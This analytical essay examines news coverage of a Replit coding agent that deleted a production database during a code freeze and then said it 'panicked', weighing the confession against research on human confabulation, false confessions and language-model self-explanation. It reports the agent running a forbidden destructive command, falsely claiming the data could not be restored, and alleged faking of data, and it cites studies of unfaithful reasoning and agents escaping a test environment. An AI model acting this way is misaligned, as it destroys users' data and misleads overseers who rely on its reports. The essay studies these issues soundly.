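| Attributed | BGR, text | 20 July or later | "The AI tells him that it … panicked" |
| Asserted | BGR, headline | 20 July or later | "Because It Panicked" |
| Asserted | Gil, next sentence | about 23 July | "This led Replit to run an unauthorized command" |
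| Asserted | SFist, headline | 26 July | "AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data" |
| Asserted | Griffin, headline | 8 October | "AI coder panics then goes rogue" |

Three of these articles appear twice because they both stated the panic as fact and attributed the claim to the agent. BGR and SFist stated it as fact in their headlines but attributed it in the text. Gil attributed it in one sentence and treated it as one in a series of causes in the next. Lack of space does little to justify the headlines, since iHeart's *AI Deletes Developer's Database, Says It "Panicked"* is shorter than BGR's and keeps the attribution.

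The choice of verb also matters, because "admitted" implies that the thing happened. The word is fair for the deletion, which Masad confirmed. Fortune's summary also applies it to the unauthorized commands and the panic, so the confirmed deletion makes the other two seem more credible. Console & PC Gaming endorsed the agent's account more openly, introducing it as a "brutally honest breakdown of what went wrong". The Stack used "claiming", which leaves open whether the account was true.

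Some outlets also made it unclear who was speaking by using "Replit" for both the company and its agent. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* reports that "Replit said it made 'a catastrophic error of judgement'", and Tom's Hardware wrote that Replit "admitted" it had panicked. A reader could easily take these for statements by the company, which had access to the logs. Masad, Replit's CEO, never mentions panic in the statements that news outlets quote.

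Someone who read about the panic in five places had probably still seen only one piece of evidence, the agent's own messages, because news outlets drew on one another's reports. SFist based its report on those from SFGate, PCMag, Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo. The iHeart station credited PC Gamer for its item, and another station, 101.5 The Fox, ran the same text, including a joke about "self-admitted panic attacks". Both stations told listeners that the agent panicked "when a command didn't work", but the agent had written that it panicked on seeing an apparently empty database.

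### Reports that the data was gone for good

Outlets handled the agent's false claim about rollback in much the same way, and here readers can check the result. By 20 July Lemkin had announced that the rollback worked, and Masad had confirmed that Replit kept backups. At least four articles published after that still got it wrong or left readers with the wrong impression:

- Hackaday's claim that everything was lost dates from 23 July and stands directly above Masad's post of 20 July, which the article embeds.
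- CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project* opens by saying that the agent trashed a user's project, "irrevocably deleting all of their work". The article goes on to quote Masad's reply.
- Console & PC Gaming called the loss "live data gone for good", and then described the refund and the fixes that Masad had announced.
- Athrappully wrote on 23 July that Lemkin lost trust in Replit "With no ability to roll back the changes". That may describe what Lemkin believed at the time. But the article later quotes Masad on the one-click restore without mentioning that Lemkin had already recovered the data.

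Fortune, Gil, Landymore, 80.lv and SFist all correctly reported that the data was recovered. SFist added that Replit had attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", the usual term for false statements that a model generates. Landymore's headline, which ends "Says Restoring It Is Impossible", accurately attributes the claim to the agent but would mislead anyone who didn't read the article, which explains that the data came back.

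Some outlets wrongly reported as fact that the database could not be rolled back. The mistake probably started with the agent, which made that claim to Lemkin, who repeated it in his early posts. Reporters who read only those posts would have had no reason to doubt it. Outlets that attributed the claim to the agent remained accurate after the rollback worked.

Outlets that reported the panic as fact relied on the same agent's word. Anyone can test a claim about rollback by trying it, but nobody can test "because it panicked" that way, so an error in that explanation may never be found.

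### Who doubted the story

The Stack was the most openly sceptical outlet. It asked whether Lemkin was gullible enough to take "the outputs of a probabilistic model as gospel", and called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". Goedecke mentions commentators who found the story "a bit too shareable to be entirely real". Masad confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin did not invent it. But shareability may well explain why the remark about panic became better known than the command that probably deleted the data.

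TechTarget quoted the agent's "catastrophic error in judgment" but left out its claim that it "panicked". It then asked industry analysts about the risks of coding agents. Volk told TechTarget that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". He was discussing generated code, but the point also applies to explanations that users request after a failure. Andrew Cornwall of the research firm Forrester said companies should not rely on "AI guardrails alone" and should apply the controls that professional developers already know.

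CPO Magazine was wrong about the recovery, but it quoted the most direct criticism of Replit. Richard Bird of the security company Singulr AI called the incident "a self-inflicted wound" because Replit had signed up 30 million users before it separated their development and production databases. These experts all explained what went wrong without relying on the agent's state of mind.

Some readers objected to the word "panic". In the comments on Tom's Hardware's article, a reader called -Fran- asked how an AI could "panic" and whether people shouldn't just call such things bugs. Another, edzieba, replied that it couldn't. When someone asks a model for its reasons, edzieba wrote, it searches its training text, "which includes plenty of excuses for failures", for something common enough to be plausible. This was a conjecture and only loosely described how a model works, but it gave other readers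 an alternative to taking the confession literally.

### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both describe the deletion without mentioning panic, but their entries differ in accuracy.

The AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly" three times in its short description of the incident. Its software classifies the incident as "Lack of capability or robustness" and the intent as "Unintentional". The intent label concerns whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it does not show whether the agent lied. The entry links to five news reports. None of their headlines mentions panic, but three describe the agent as lying, including one with the words "told fibs galore".

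The OECD entry sounds equally neutral because it leaves out the agent's "panic" and describes a "malfunction". But it is not reliable, since it presents the doubtful cover-up and the supposed permanent data loss as facts.

Some news reports accused the agent of deception. NDTV's headline, *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology*, asserts a cover-up, though it doesn't mention panic. Red Hot Cyber explains confabulation, then writes of the Replit agent, "It lied." A claim that the agent meant to deceive needs as much evidence as a claim that it panicked, and is a more serious accusation.

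### How common this language is

Emotional language seems to be rare in news about language models. For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 articles about AI published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets on several continents. They narrowed these down to 1,631 articles mainly about language models, used software to find 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject, and coded those sentences by hand.

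Of the articles about language models, 45.5 percent described the model as an agent, something that acts. Only 8.8 percent attributed thinking or similar mental abilities to it, and the researchers found none that attributed emotion or experience. About 6 percent of the sentences denied that a model had agency.

By that standard, "panicked" is very unusual. However, the articles predate the Replit incident, and the method may miss phrases with a pronoun as the subject, such as "because it panicked". Still, the result suggests that journalists seldom attribute emotions to software unprompted, and in this case the agent had already used the word.

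Chatbots have made news reports more likely to present AI as a thinker or speaker, because they give reporters something to quote. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They searched for sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker. The number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent because total coverage grew faster. In the samples they read, phrases such as "AI said" became noticeably more common after the launch.

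Classifying language as anthropomorphic, meaning that it attributes human traits to something that isn't human, is partly a matter of judgment. The study's two annotators agreed on only 65 percent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 percent of the later ones. The annotator with a computer science background saw less anthropomorphism than the one trained in social science.

Ryazanov and colleagues also distinguish several reasons for humanizing language, including convenience, entertainment and a belief that the technology thinks or feels. Much of the Replit coverage seems to have used it for entertainment. Landymore described the agent as writing "as if depleted of any will to exist", and the iHeart item asked whether its makers had modelled it on Woody Allen. These writers probably did not think the software had suffered, but a joke can still mislead readers about what caused the deletion.

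Headlines are especially prone to such language. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) hides the name of a technology in a sentence and has a language model estimate whether a human pronoun, such as "she", fits the gap better than "it". News headlines scored higher than research paper abstracts, and "say" was one of the most typical verbs in high-scoring headlines. So even a careful attribution such as "AI says it panicked" makes the software sound somewhat human, although it commits the outlet to much less than "AI panicked" does.

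### Does the wording change what readers think?

Critics worry that describing AI in human terms shifts blame away from companies. Brookings, a think tank, argues that it can "dilute accountability" by presenting the results of human choices as the system's own judgment. The Replit story seems an obvious example, because "it panicked" directs attention to the agent and away from the company's decision to let it work on live data.

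In the best experiment on the question, humanizing descriptions of AI had little or no immediate effect on readers' views of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanizing or a plain version. For instance, the humanizing version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

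The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including how participants divided responsibility for harm between the user, the developer and the AI. They compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes, including all three measures of responsibility, and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers.

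A separate group of participants read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and afterward had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. A text's claims about AI seem to have mattered more than its use of humanizing verbs.

This counts against the strongest claims about the harm such language does, at least after a single reading. But the experiment used general explanatory texts, not reports of an accident, and it didn't ask participants why a particular event had happened. "Because it panicked" gives a cause for the deletion, so it changes the report's content as well as its wording. Researchers could test its effect by showing some people BGR's headline and others the same headline without its last three words, then asking both groups what caused the deletion.

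### The case for the press

The press can reasonably defend its use of the confession, which was news whether or not it was true. Most of the passages in the table quote or attribute it. Nguyen and Wischnewski also do not condemn all humanizing language, because journalists use it to criticize AI as well as to promote it. Calling a chatbot a "bullshitter", for example, criticizes it by attributing a human vice to it.

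Journalists can quote the agent's statement that it "panicked" in a clearly marked quotation without breaking existing guidance. In August 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. The chapter advises journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, according to Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, the language writer Mignon Fogarty says that since AI has no feelings, a journalist shouldn't write that it is "excited to help you", a rule that BGR's headline breaks.

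The Associated Press also tells journalists not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say. Journalists could sensibly treat a product's statements about itself the same way. In the Replit case, it would have been enough to add one sentence saying that nobody had verified the agent's explanation and that its claim about rollback had turned out to be false.

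Stricter rules quickly become hard to follow. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that humanizing descriptions hide the limitations of AI systems, and they object even to writing that AI makes "mistakes". A reporter who accepted this could not write that the agent made a mistake when it deleted the database. Reporters may use humanizing language partly because it is hard to avoid, but EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, suggests that outlets may also choose dramatic wording to attract views. That is plausible for a headline about a panicking AI, but there is no direct evidence of it in the Replit coverage.

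The argument resumed in September 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a dramatic account of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who helped research Patel's essay. Mallen said it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without humanizing language. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini argued that Patel's language hid the real cause, the agents' training.

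Seth's comparison would not help a reporter much, because no programmer wrote code telling Replit's agent to wipe the database. Catalini's objection is more useful, since a reporter can use it to check whether a humanizing word has replaced a better explanation. BGR's headline used "panicked" in this way, even though Masad had already announced that Replit was separating its databases to prevent a repeat.

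Mallen's point is strongest for words that describe what agents visibly do. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents recruited one another and handed out assignments, which is difficult to describe without verbs normally used for people. "Panicked", however, describes a state that nobody observed. A reporter could describe everything the Replit agent was known to have done without that word, and then quote "panicked" as something the agent wrote afterwards.

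## What it means to call the confession post-hoc narration

Calling the confession post-hoc narration means claiming that the agent composed a plausible reason for the deletion without drawing on whatever caused it. The agent wrote that it had panicked only after it had run the command, but that timing alone doesn't make the explanation false, since people usually explain their actions afterwards and are often right.

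### Remembering, introspecting, lying and narrating

Suppose a driver swerves into a ditch and tells the police that a cat ran out. He is remembering if he saw the cat and still recalls it, and lying if he recalls looking at his phone and mentions a cat to mislead them. His account is post-hoc narration if the crash wiped out his memory of the few seconds before it, and he infers from the skid marks and a cat beside the road that he must have swerved to avoid it.

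Introspection concerns a state of mind, not an event on the road. The driver is introspecting if he says he is frightened, he is in fact frightened, and his fear causes him to say so. To report that he was frightened a minute ago, he also needs a memory of the fear or some other access to it.

The narrating driver believes what he says and may well be right about the cat, but his answer has no causal link to the swerve. If a dog had run out instead, a driver who remembered it would say so, while the narrating driver would see the cat by the road and still blame it.

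A single message can mix these kinds of account. The agent probably based its statement that it ran a schema push on a record of its commands, which would have been different if it had run something else. Its statement that it panicked was not based on any such record.

### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists have long suspected that people narrate their reasons after the fact more often than they realise. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

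Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general ideas about what causes what. For example, a finer knit seems a more sensible reason to prefer a stocking than its position on a table. These ideas are often correct, so people's explanations are also correct when the real cause is an obvious one.

People can also credit an obvious reason instead of the real one. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most missed one solution, tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, until Maier casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found it within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had first watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirling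 weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

People who explain their own actions may not realize they are guessing. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. *Creative brains* recounts how one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a winter scene. His right hand then picked out a picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel, which went with the snow. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so he should have said he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. Instead he began his reply with "Oh, that's simple", as *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes it, and explained that you need a shovel to clean the chicken coop.

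Later work has complicated the idea that the two halves of the brain are isolated from each other in split-brain patients. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that these patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view and report them in speech. But noticing that something appeared doesn't mean knowing that it was a snow scene, and the patient's explanation didn't mention the snow.

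People with intact brains do something similar. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which woman was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent.

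Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations for swapped photographs must have been invented, because they cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Since invented reasons sounded like truthful ones, the vividness of "panicked instead of thinking" does not show whether that explanation was truthful or invented.

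### When people do know their own reasons

More recent evidence suggests that people know their own minds better than earlier research indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that some earlier studies misjudged people by assuming that everyone weighs options in the same way. In their five studies, 1,144 participants each made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then estimated how much each feature had mattered to them.

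The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices and compared them with the weights participants reported. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people guessed the weights less accurately, even though they saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money for accuracy. The participants evidently knew something about their decisions that observers did not infer from the choices alone.

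Nisbett and Wilson had proposed the same comparison with outsiders as the test of real awareness. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, people read a job applicant's file, judged her, and said how five facts about her had influenced them. For judgments of her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects. Outsiders who had read only a summary of the facts did slightly better, at 0.98. Both groups were probably using common knowledge about what makes someone seem intelligent, so the accuracy of the participants' reports isn't good evidence of self-knowledge.

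*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study does not test introspection. It says the study asks people about the causes of a decision rather than the process of deciding, and confuses introspection with reasoning and looking back. If that is right, the study is poor evidence that introspection is untrustworthy. But the objection does little to support the agent's confession, because Lemkin also asked for the cause of a past action. On this view, an answer the agent reached by reasoning from the record would not be introspection either.

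### When an accusation supplies the story

The human studies closest to Lemkin's questioning are about false confessions. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), the psychologists Kassin and Kiechel gave 75 students a typing task and warned them not to touch the ALT key. After a minute the researchers made the computer crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first. In some sessions an accomplice of the researchers claimed to have seen the student press it.

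*Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) summarises the results. When the typing was slow and there was no witness, 35 percent signed a confession and none seemed to believe it. When the typing was fast and the accomplice claimed to be a witness, everyone signed, and 65 percent then told someone waiting outside that they had caused the crash. Across all sessions, 69 percent signed, 28 percent came to believe they were guilty, and 9 percent invented details to support that belief.

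Horselenberg and colleagues then ran a version in which signing cost students 80 percent of their fee. 82 percent still signed, and 58 percent described when, why and how they had hit the key. The wording of the question may have contributed. Kassin and Kiechel had told students to try to recollect how the crash happened, while the later researchers asked what could have happened, which encourages guessing.

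Police interrogations can have the same effect. *Police-Induced Confessions* (Kassin et al., 2025) describes the case of Gary Gauger, who found his parents stabbed to death on the family farm in Illinois. Detectives falsely told him that he had failed a polygraph and that they had found blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom. Gauger concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. Courts later convicted two members of a motorcycle gang of the murders.

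Unlike Gauger and the students, the Replit agent almost certainly did delete the data it confessed to deleting. The useful parallel is with the invented details, since students who accepted that they must have pressed the key could then explain how they had done it. Even that parallel is imperfect, because the agent seems to have introduced the word "panicked" itself.

### What a language model has to go on

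When someone asks a model "why did you do that?", the model can draw on the text in its context. The Replit agent mentioned the push and quoted Drizzle's "No changes detected", so its context probably still held those lines or a summary of them.

It also has the computation it carries out on that text. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. It revises that list through many layers of calculation, drawing on the words that came before. It then calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. If a model has anything like panic, it must be a pattern in these numbers.

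When the model writes its explanation, it can still use the numbers it computed for earlier words in its context, including the words of the deletion command. The software either stores those numbers or calculates them again. In the usual design, each word's numbers depend only on that word and the text before it, so the same model rereading the same text gets essentially the same numbers, whatever the user typed afterwards. In this respect a model may be better placed than the driver who has lost his memory.

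That access can fail in practice. Agent platforms often shorten long sessions by replacing old messages with a summary, which also discards the numbers computed for those messages. Access also fails when a different model writes the explanation, which may have happened here. If Opus 4 ran the command and Sonnet 4 explained it, Sonnet could read what Opus had written but could not recover Opus's internal states.

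Random selection also makes it harder to explain the action by a motive. Suppose the model gave a 70 percent probability to asking Lemkin what to do and 30 percent to running the push, and the software randomly picked the push. The probabilities would still need explaining, but no motive would explain why the agent ran the push this time and not another time with the same context.

Even when the earlier states are available, the model may not use them to answer. It can produce a fluent explanation from the words alone, because its training text is full of people explaining accidents. Only experiments can show whether a model also uses the earlier states.

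### Building the confession from the record

The agent could have written most of its list from the context alone. "Saw empty database queries" could come from the output of a query, and the destructive command from the push that the agent said came next. The freeze and the instruction in replit.md make that command a violation, and Lemkin's objection supplies the phrase "without permission". His anger also sets the tone for a reply that calls the loss catastrophic.

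The record would then contain an alarming result followed by a forbidden command, with no reason in between. People apologizing for technical accidents often fill such a gap by saying that they saw something frightening, acted before thinking, and are sorry, an explanation that "panicked" fits exactly.

The agent may also have said it "panicked" because the disaster was so large. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people expect large effects to have large causes. They cite interviews in which insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their poor sleep and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed. A model trained on human explanations could easily pick up the same habit. A routine push after a change to a table definition seems too dull a reason for wiping a database, but it is at least as likely a cause as panic.

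Rao (2026), in an AI-assisted essay about a different group of agents, calls this kind of error "narrative overcompletion". A real cue brings a familiar story to mind, and the narrator then adds details from that story without evidence for them. For example, seeing a hospital might reasonably make you think of surgery, but it isn't evidence that you are a great surgeon facing an emergency. In the Replit case, the cue would be the empty query and the added detail would be the panic.

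The agent's other explanation, that it thought the push was safe, could come from Drizzle's message in the same log. That would explain why the two accounts conflict, since each fits a different line of the log. The agent mentioned panic more than once, but this doesn't strengthen the claim that it panicked. Goedecke argues that a model's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones, so the second mention may only echo the first.

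This shows that the agent could have composed the confession from its context, but not that it did. "Post-hoc narration" is itself a hypothesis about what caused the confession, so stating as fact that the agent made up the panic also goes beyond the evidence.

### The argument and its weak points

A more cautious argument does not need to settle how the agent produced the sentence:

1. The agent wrote that it had panicked after the deletion, in reply to an accusation.
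2. It would probably have written this whether or not a panic-like state had caused the command.
3. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that such a state caused the command.

The conclusion follows from the second premise by a standard rule of probability. A statement is strong evidence for a hypothesis if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In symbols, with S for the sentence and P for the hypothesis that a panic-like state caused the command:

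odds of P after reading S = odds of P before × (probability of S if P is true ÷ probability of S if P is false)

*Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which an accomplice tempted some students into sharing an answer they were supposed to work out alone. An interrogator who did not know who was guilty then accused every student of cheating. When the interrogator neither played down the offence nor offered a deal, 46 percent of the guilty and 6 percent of the innocent signed a confession, a ratio of 7.67. When the interrogator did both, the figures rose to 87 and 43 percent, and the ratio fell to 2.02.

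Suppose a reader gives the panic hypothesis a 10 percent chance before seeing the confession. A ratio of 7.67 would raise that to 46 percent, a ratio of 2.02 would raise it to 18 percent, and a ratio of 1 would leave it at 10 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the ratio for the Replit agent. Russano's students knew whether they had cheated, but their confessions still lost most of their value as evidence under pressure. Pressure could also make the agent's confession weak evidence, even if the agent had access to its earlier states.

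The first premise, that the agent wrote its confession after the deletion, is secure but proves little by itself. Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes and memory fades. A model's context does not fade that way, so what matters is whether the earlier text is still there and what the user has added since. The model can also recompute its earlier states from that text, so writing the confession afterwards does not rule out access to them.

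Anything the agent wrote just before the command would be better evidence than the confession. Some coding agents write out their reasoning before they act. If Replit's log contained the line "The database is empty, I have to fix this immediately" directly before the command, neither Lemkin's anger nor knowledge of what the command had done could have shaped that line. The line would also have been part of the context that led to the command.

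Rao points out that agents' written reasoning in general is not a transcript of the model's computation, and such a line would be no exception. Rao suggests changing the reasoning, keeping other conditions roughly the same, and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, the written reasoning helped steer the agent, though it could still misdescribe why the agent acted. Nobody has published any reasoning from Lemkin's session.

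The argument depends on the second premise, and so far the evidence for it is indirect. The human studies make it plausible, the context could have supplied almost everything in the confession, and the agent was confidently wrong about rollback in the same conversation. A sceptic could fairly reply that a model is not a person and that none of this evidence shows how the agent would have answered if the cause had been different.

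Researchers with the full text of the session and the same version of the model could measure something close to that. They would rerun the session many times up to the point of the deletion. In some runs the model would choose the push, and whenever it chose something else, the researchers would edit the record to show the push, much as Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs. They would then question every copy using Lemkin's words.

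If the model wrote "I panicked" about as often for pushes it had not chosen as for pushes it had, the sentence would not depend on what caused the command, and the second premise would hold. If it wrote this mainly about its own choices, the premise would be doubtful. Repeating the test with a neutral request, such as "List each command you ran and the reason for it", would show how much the accusation contributed to the answer.

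The researchers could also give the record to engineers, or to a different model, and ask why the agent had run the push. If these outsiders suggested panic as often as the agent did, the agent's answer would require no inside knowledge. If the agent's answers changed with its own decisions in ways that outsiders could not match, it would have passed the test that Morris and colleagues set for people. Linking the word "panicked" to a panic-like state would also require a way to detect such a state in the model without asking it.

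## What experiments show about models explaining themselves

The confession is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command if it would have written "I panicked" whatever the cause. Nobody has tested this on Replit's agent, but researchers have run similar tests on other language models. In most of these experiments, they set up the real cause of an output themselves, so they can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

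### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with added text that suggested a particular answer, then read the models' step-by-step reasoning. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text significantly changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their reasoning.

Newer "reasoning models" write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave these models hints and found that they often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

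Reasoning models sometimes acknowledge a hint in their working but not in their answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the working and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When the hint was of a type Young labels unethical, they acknowledged it only in the working in 62.7 percent of cases. Across all hint types, they mentioned it in neither in 11.8 percent of cases. The Replit agent's unpublished working, if it wrote any, could likewise have contained a reason missing from its messages to Lemkin.

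The percentages in this research depend heavily on the grading. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic grader judged 69.7 percent of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6 percent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence may still be right about others.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted reasons into models' reasoning traces. In one case, the inserted reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models did not disclose them.

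A model can also give a complete explanation that describes the wrong process. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model adds two numbers. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had probably learned from people's explanations of addition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this work as an example of models describing their own calculations inaccurately.

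### Evidence of some self-knowledge

Other experiments suggest that models have information about themselves that outsiders do not. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers without writing the answers out. In a typical question, the model received the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its own continuation.

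At first, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour, and its average accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To test whether this required inside knowledge, they trained a Llama model on its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. Llama's accuracy in predicting itself was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's in predicting Llama, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

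Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by working out internally what it would write, then picking out the feature it was asked about. That would be real introspective access, but of little use to Lemkin, because a model could work out which command it would run without working out why. The method also failed on longer outputs such as stories. Lindsey reports another objection, that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is simply most similar to itself.

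Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as a Macbeth looking for a flat. Random numbers set how much each of five features, such as ceiling height, mattered to each character. The training text included only the resulting choices, 50 for each character, and never the numbers.

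In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The stated weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights revealed by the models' choices. Copies that had not been trained to use those weights scored 0.10 and -0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. Training the models to report their weights accurately raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. It also improved reports of weights that the researchers had not instilled, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

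This is the best evidence that a model can state real reasons for its choices. But Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, since training them to choose in a certain way may also have trained them to describe themselves that way. The models' reports also concern stable preferences across many choices, while Lemkin asked the agent about a single choice.

Newer work on ordinary models is less encouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations covering lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up correct answers when users objected. They then asked the models to predict how often they would behave in these ways. The twelve test subjects included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without reasoning.

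| What the researchers used as the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

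The models seem to have described AI assistants in general. Frontier models did no better at identifying their own tendencies. The result suggests that users can't expect such self-knowledge from a model that hasn't been trained for it, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models specifically for the task.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The Replit agent instead exaggerated the damage. This is probably because the models were asked to forecast their behaviour, while the agent was responding to an accusation.

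### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the experiment that most resembles Lemkin's questioning, because in it a model answers questions about something already in its own transcript. The experiment uses a technique called concept injection. Researchers record the internal numbers a model produces when it is about to discuss a concept, subtract the average for other concepts, and treat the remainder as that concept's pattern. They can then add the pattern to the model's internal numbers while it reads something unrelated.

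The test goes as follows:

1. The model reads a sentence, and the prompt asks which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the transcript, the model appears to have said it.
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the test, but this time adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal numbers while it reads the sentence, before the word appears.

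Without the added pattern, the models typically replied, correctly, that the word was an accident. They said this significantly less often when the pattern was added. The text was the same in both cases, so the models must have drawn on their earlier internal numbers as well as the text.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with those from injecting the pattern for a different word. Injecting the right pattern only after "bread" had appeared did not have a similar effect, so the timing mattered. The models could also still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply garbled what they read. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect of the Claude models Lindsey tested.

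This counts against the idea that a model can only reread its transcript and guess. But when the trick worked, the models also invented reasons for having thought of the word. The real reason was that a researcher had put it there. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model stated its made-up reason confidently, and in the "bread" example it began to give one and then backed away from it. So a model could use a real internal state to judge whether it had meant the word, and in the same answer make up the explanation of why.

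*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-70B judges whether it wrote the start of its own answer. The researchers gave the model open requests such as "Think of a food" and asked it afterwards whether someone else had started its answer. When they replaced the model's stored internal numbers for the request with those from a request about haggis, without changing the text, the model reported that someone else had started an answer it had written freely. Similar swaps worked in all eight subjects they tried, though in some only at certain moments.

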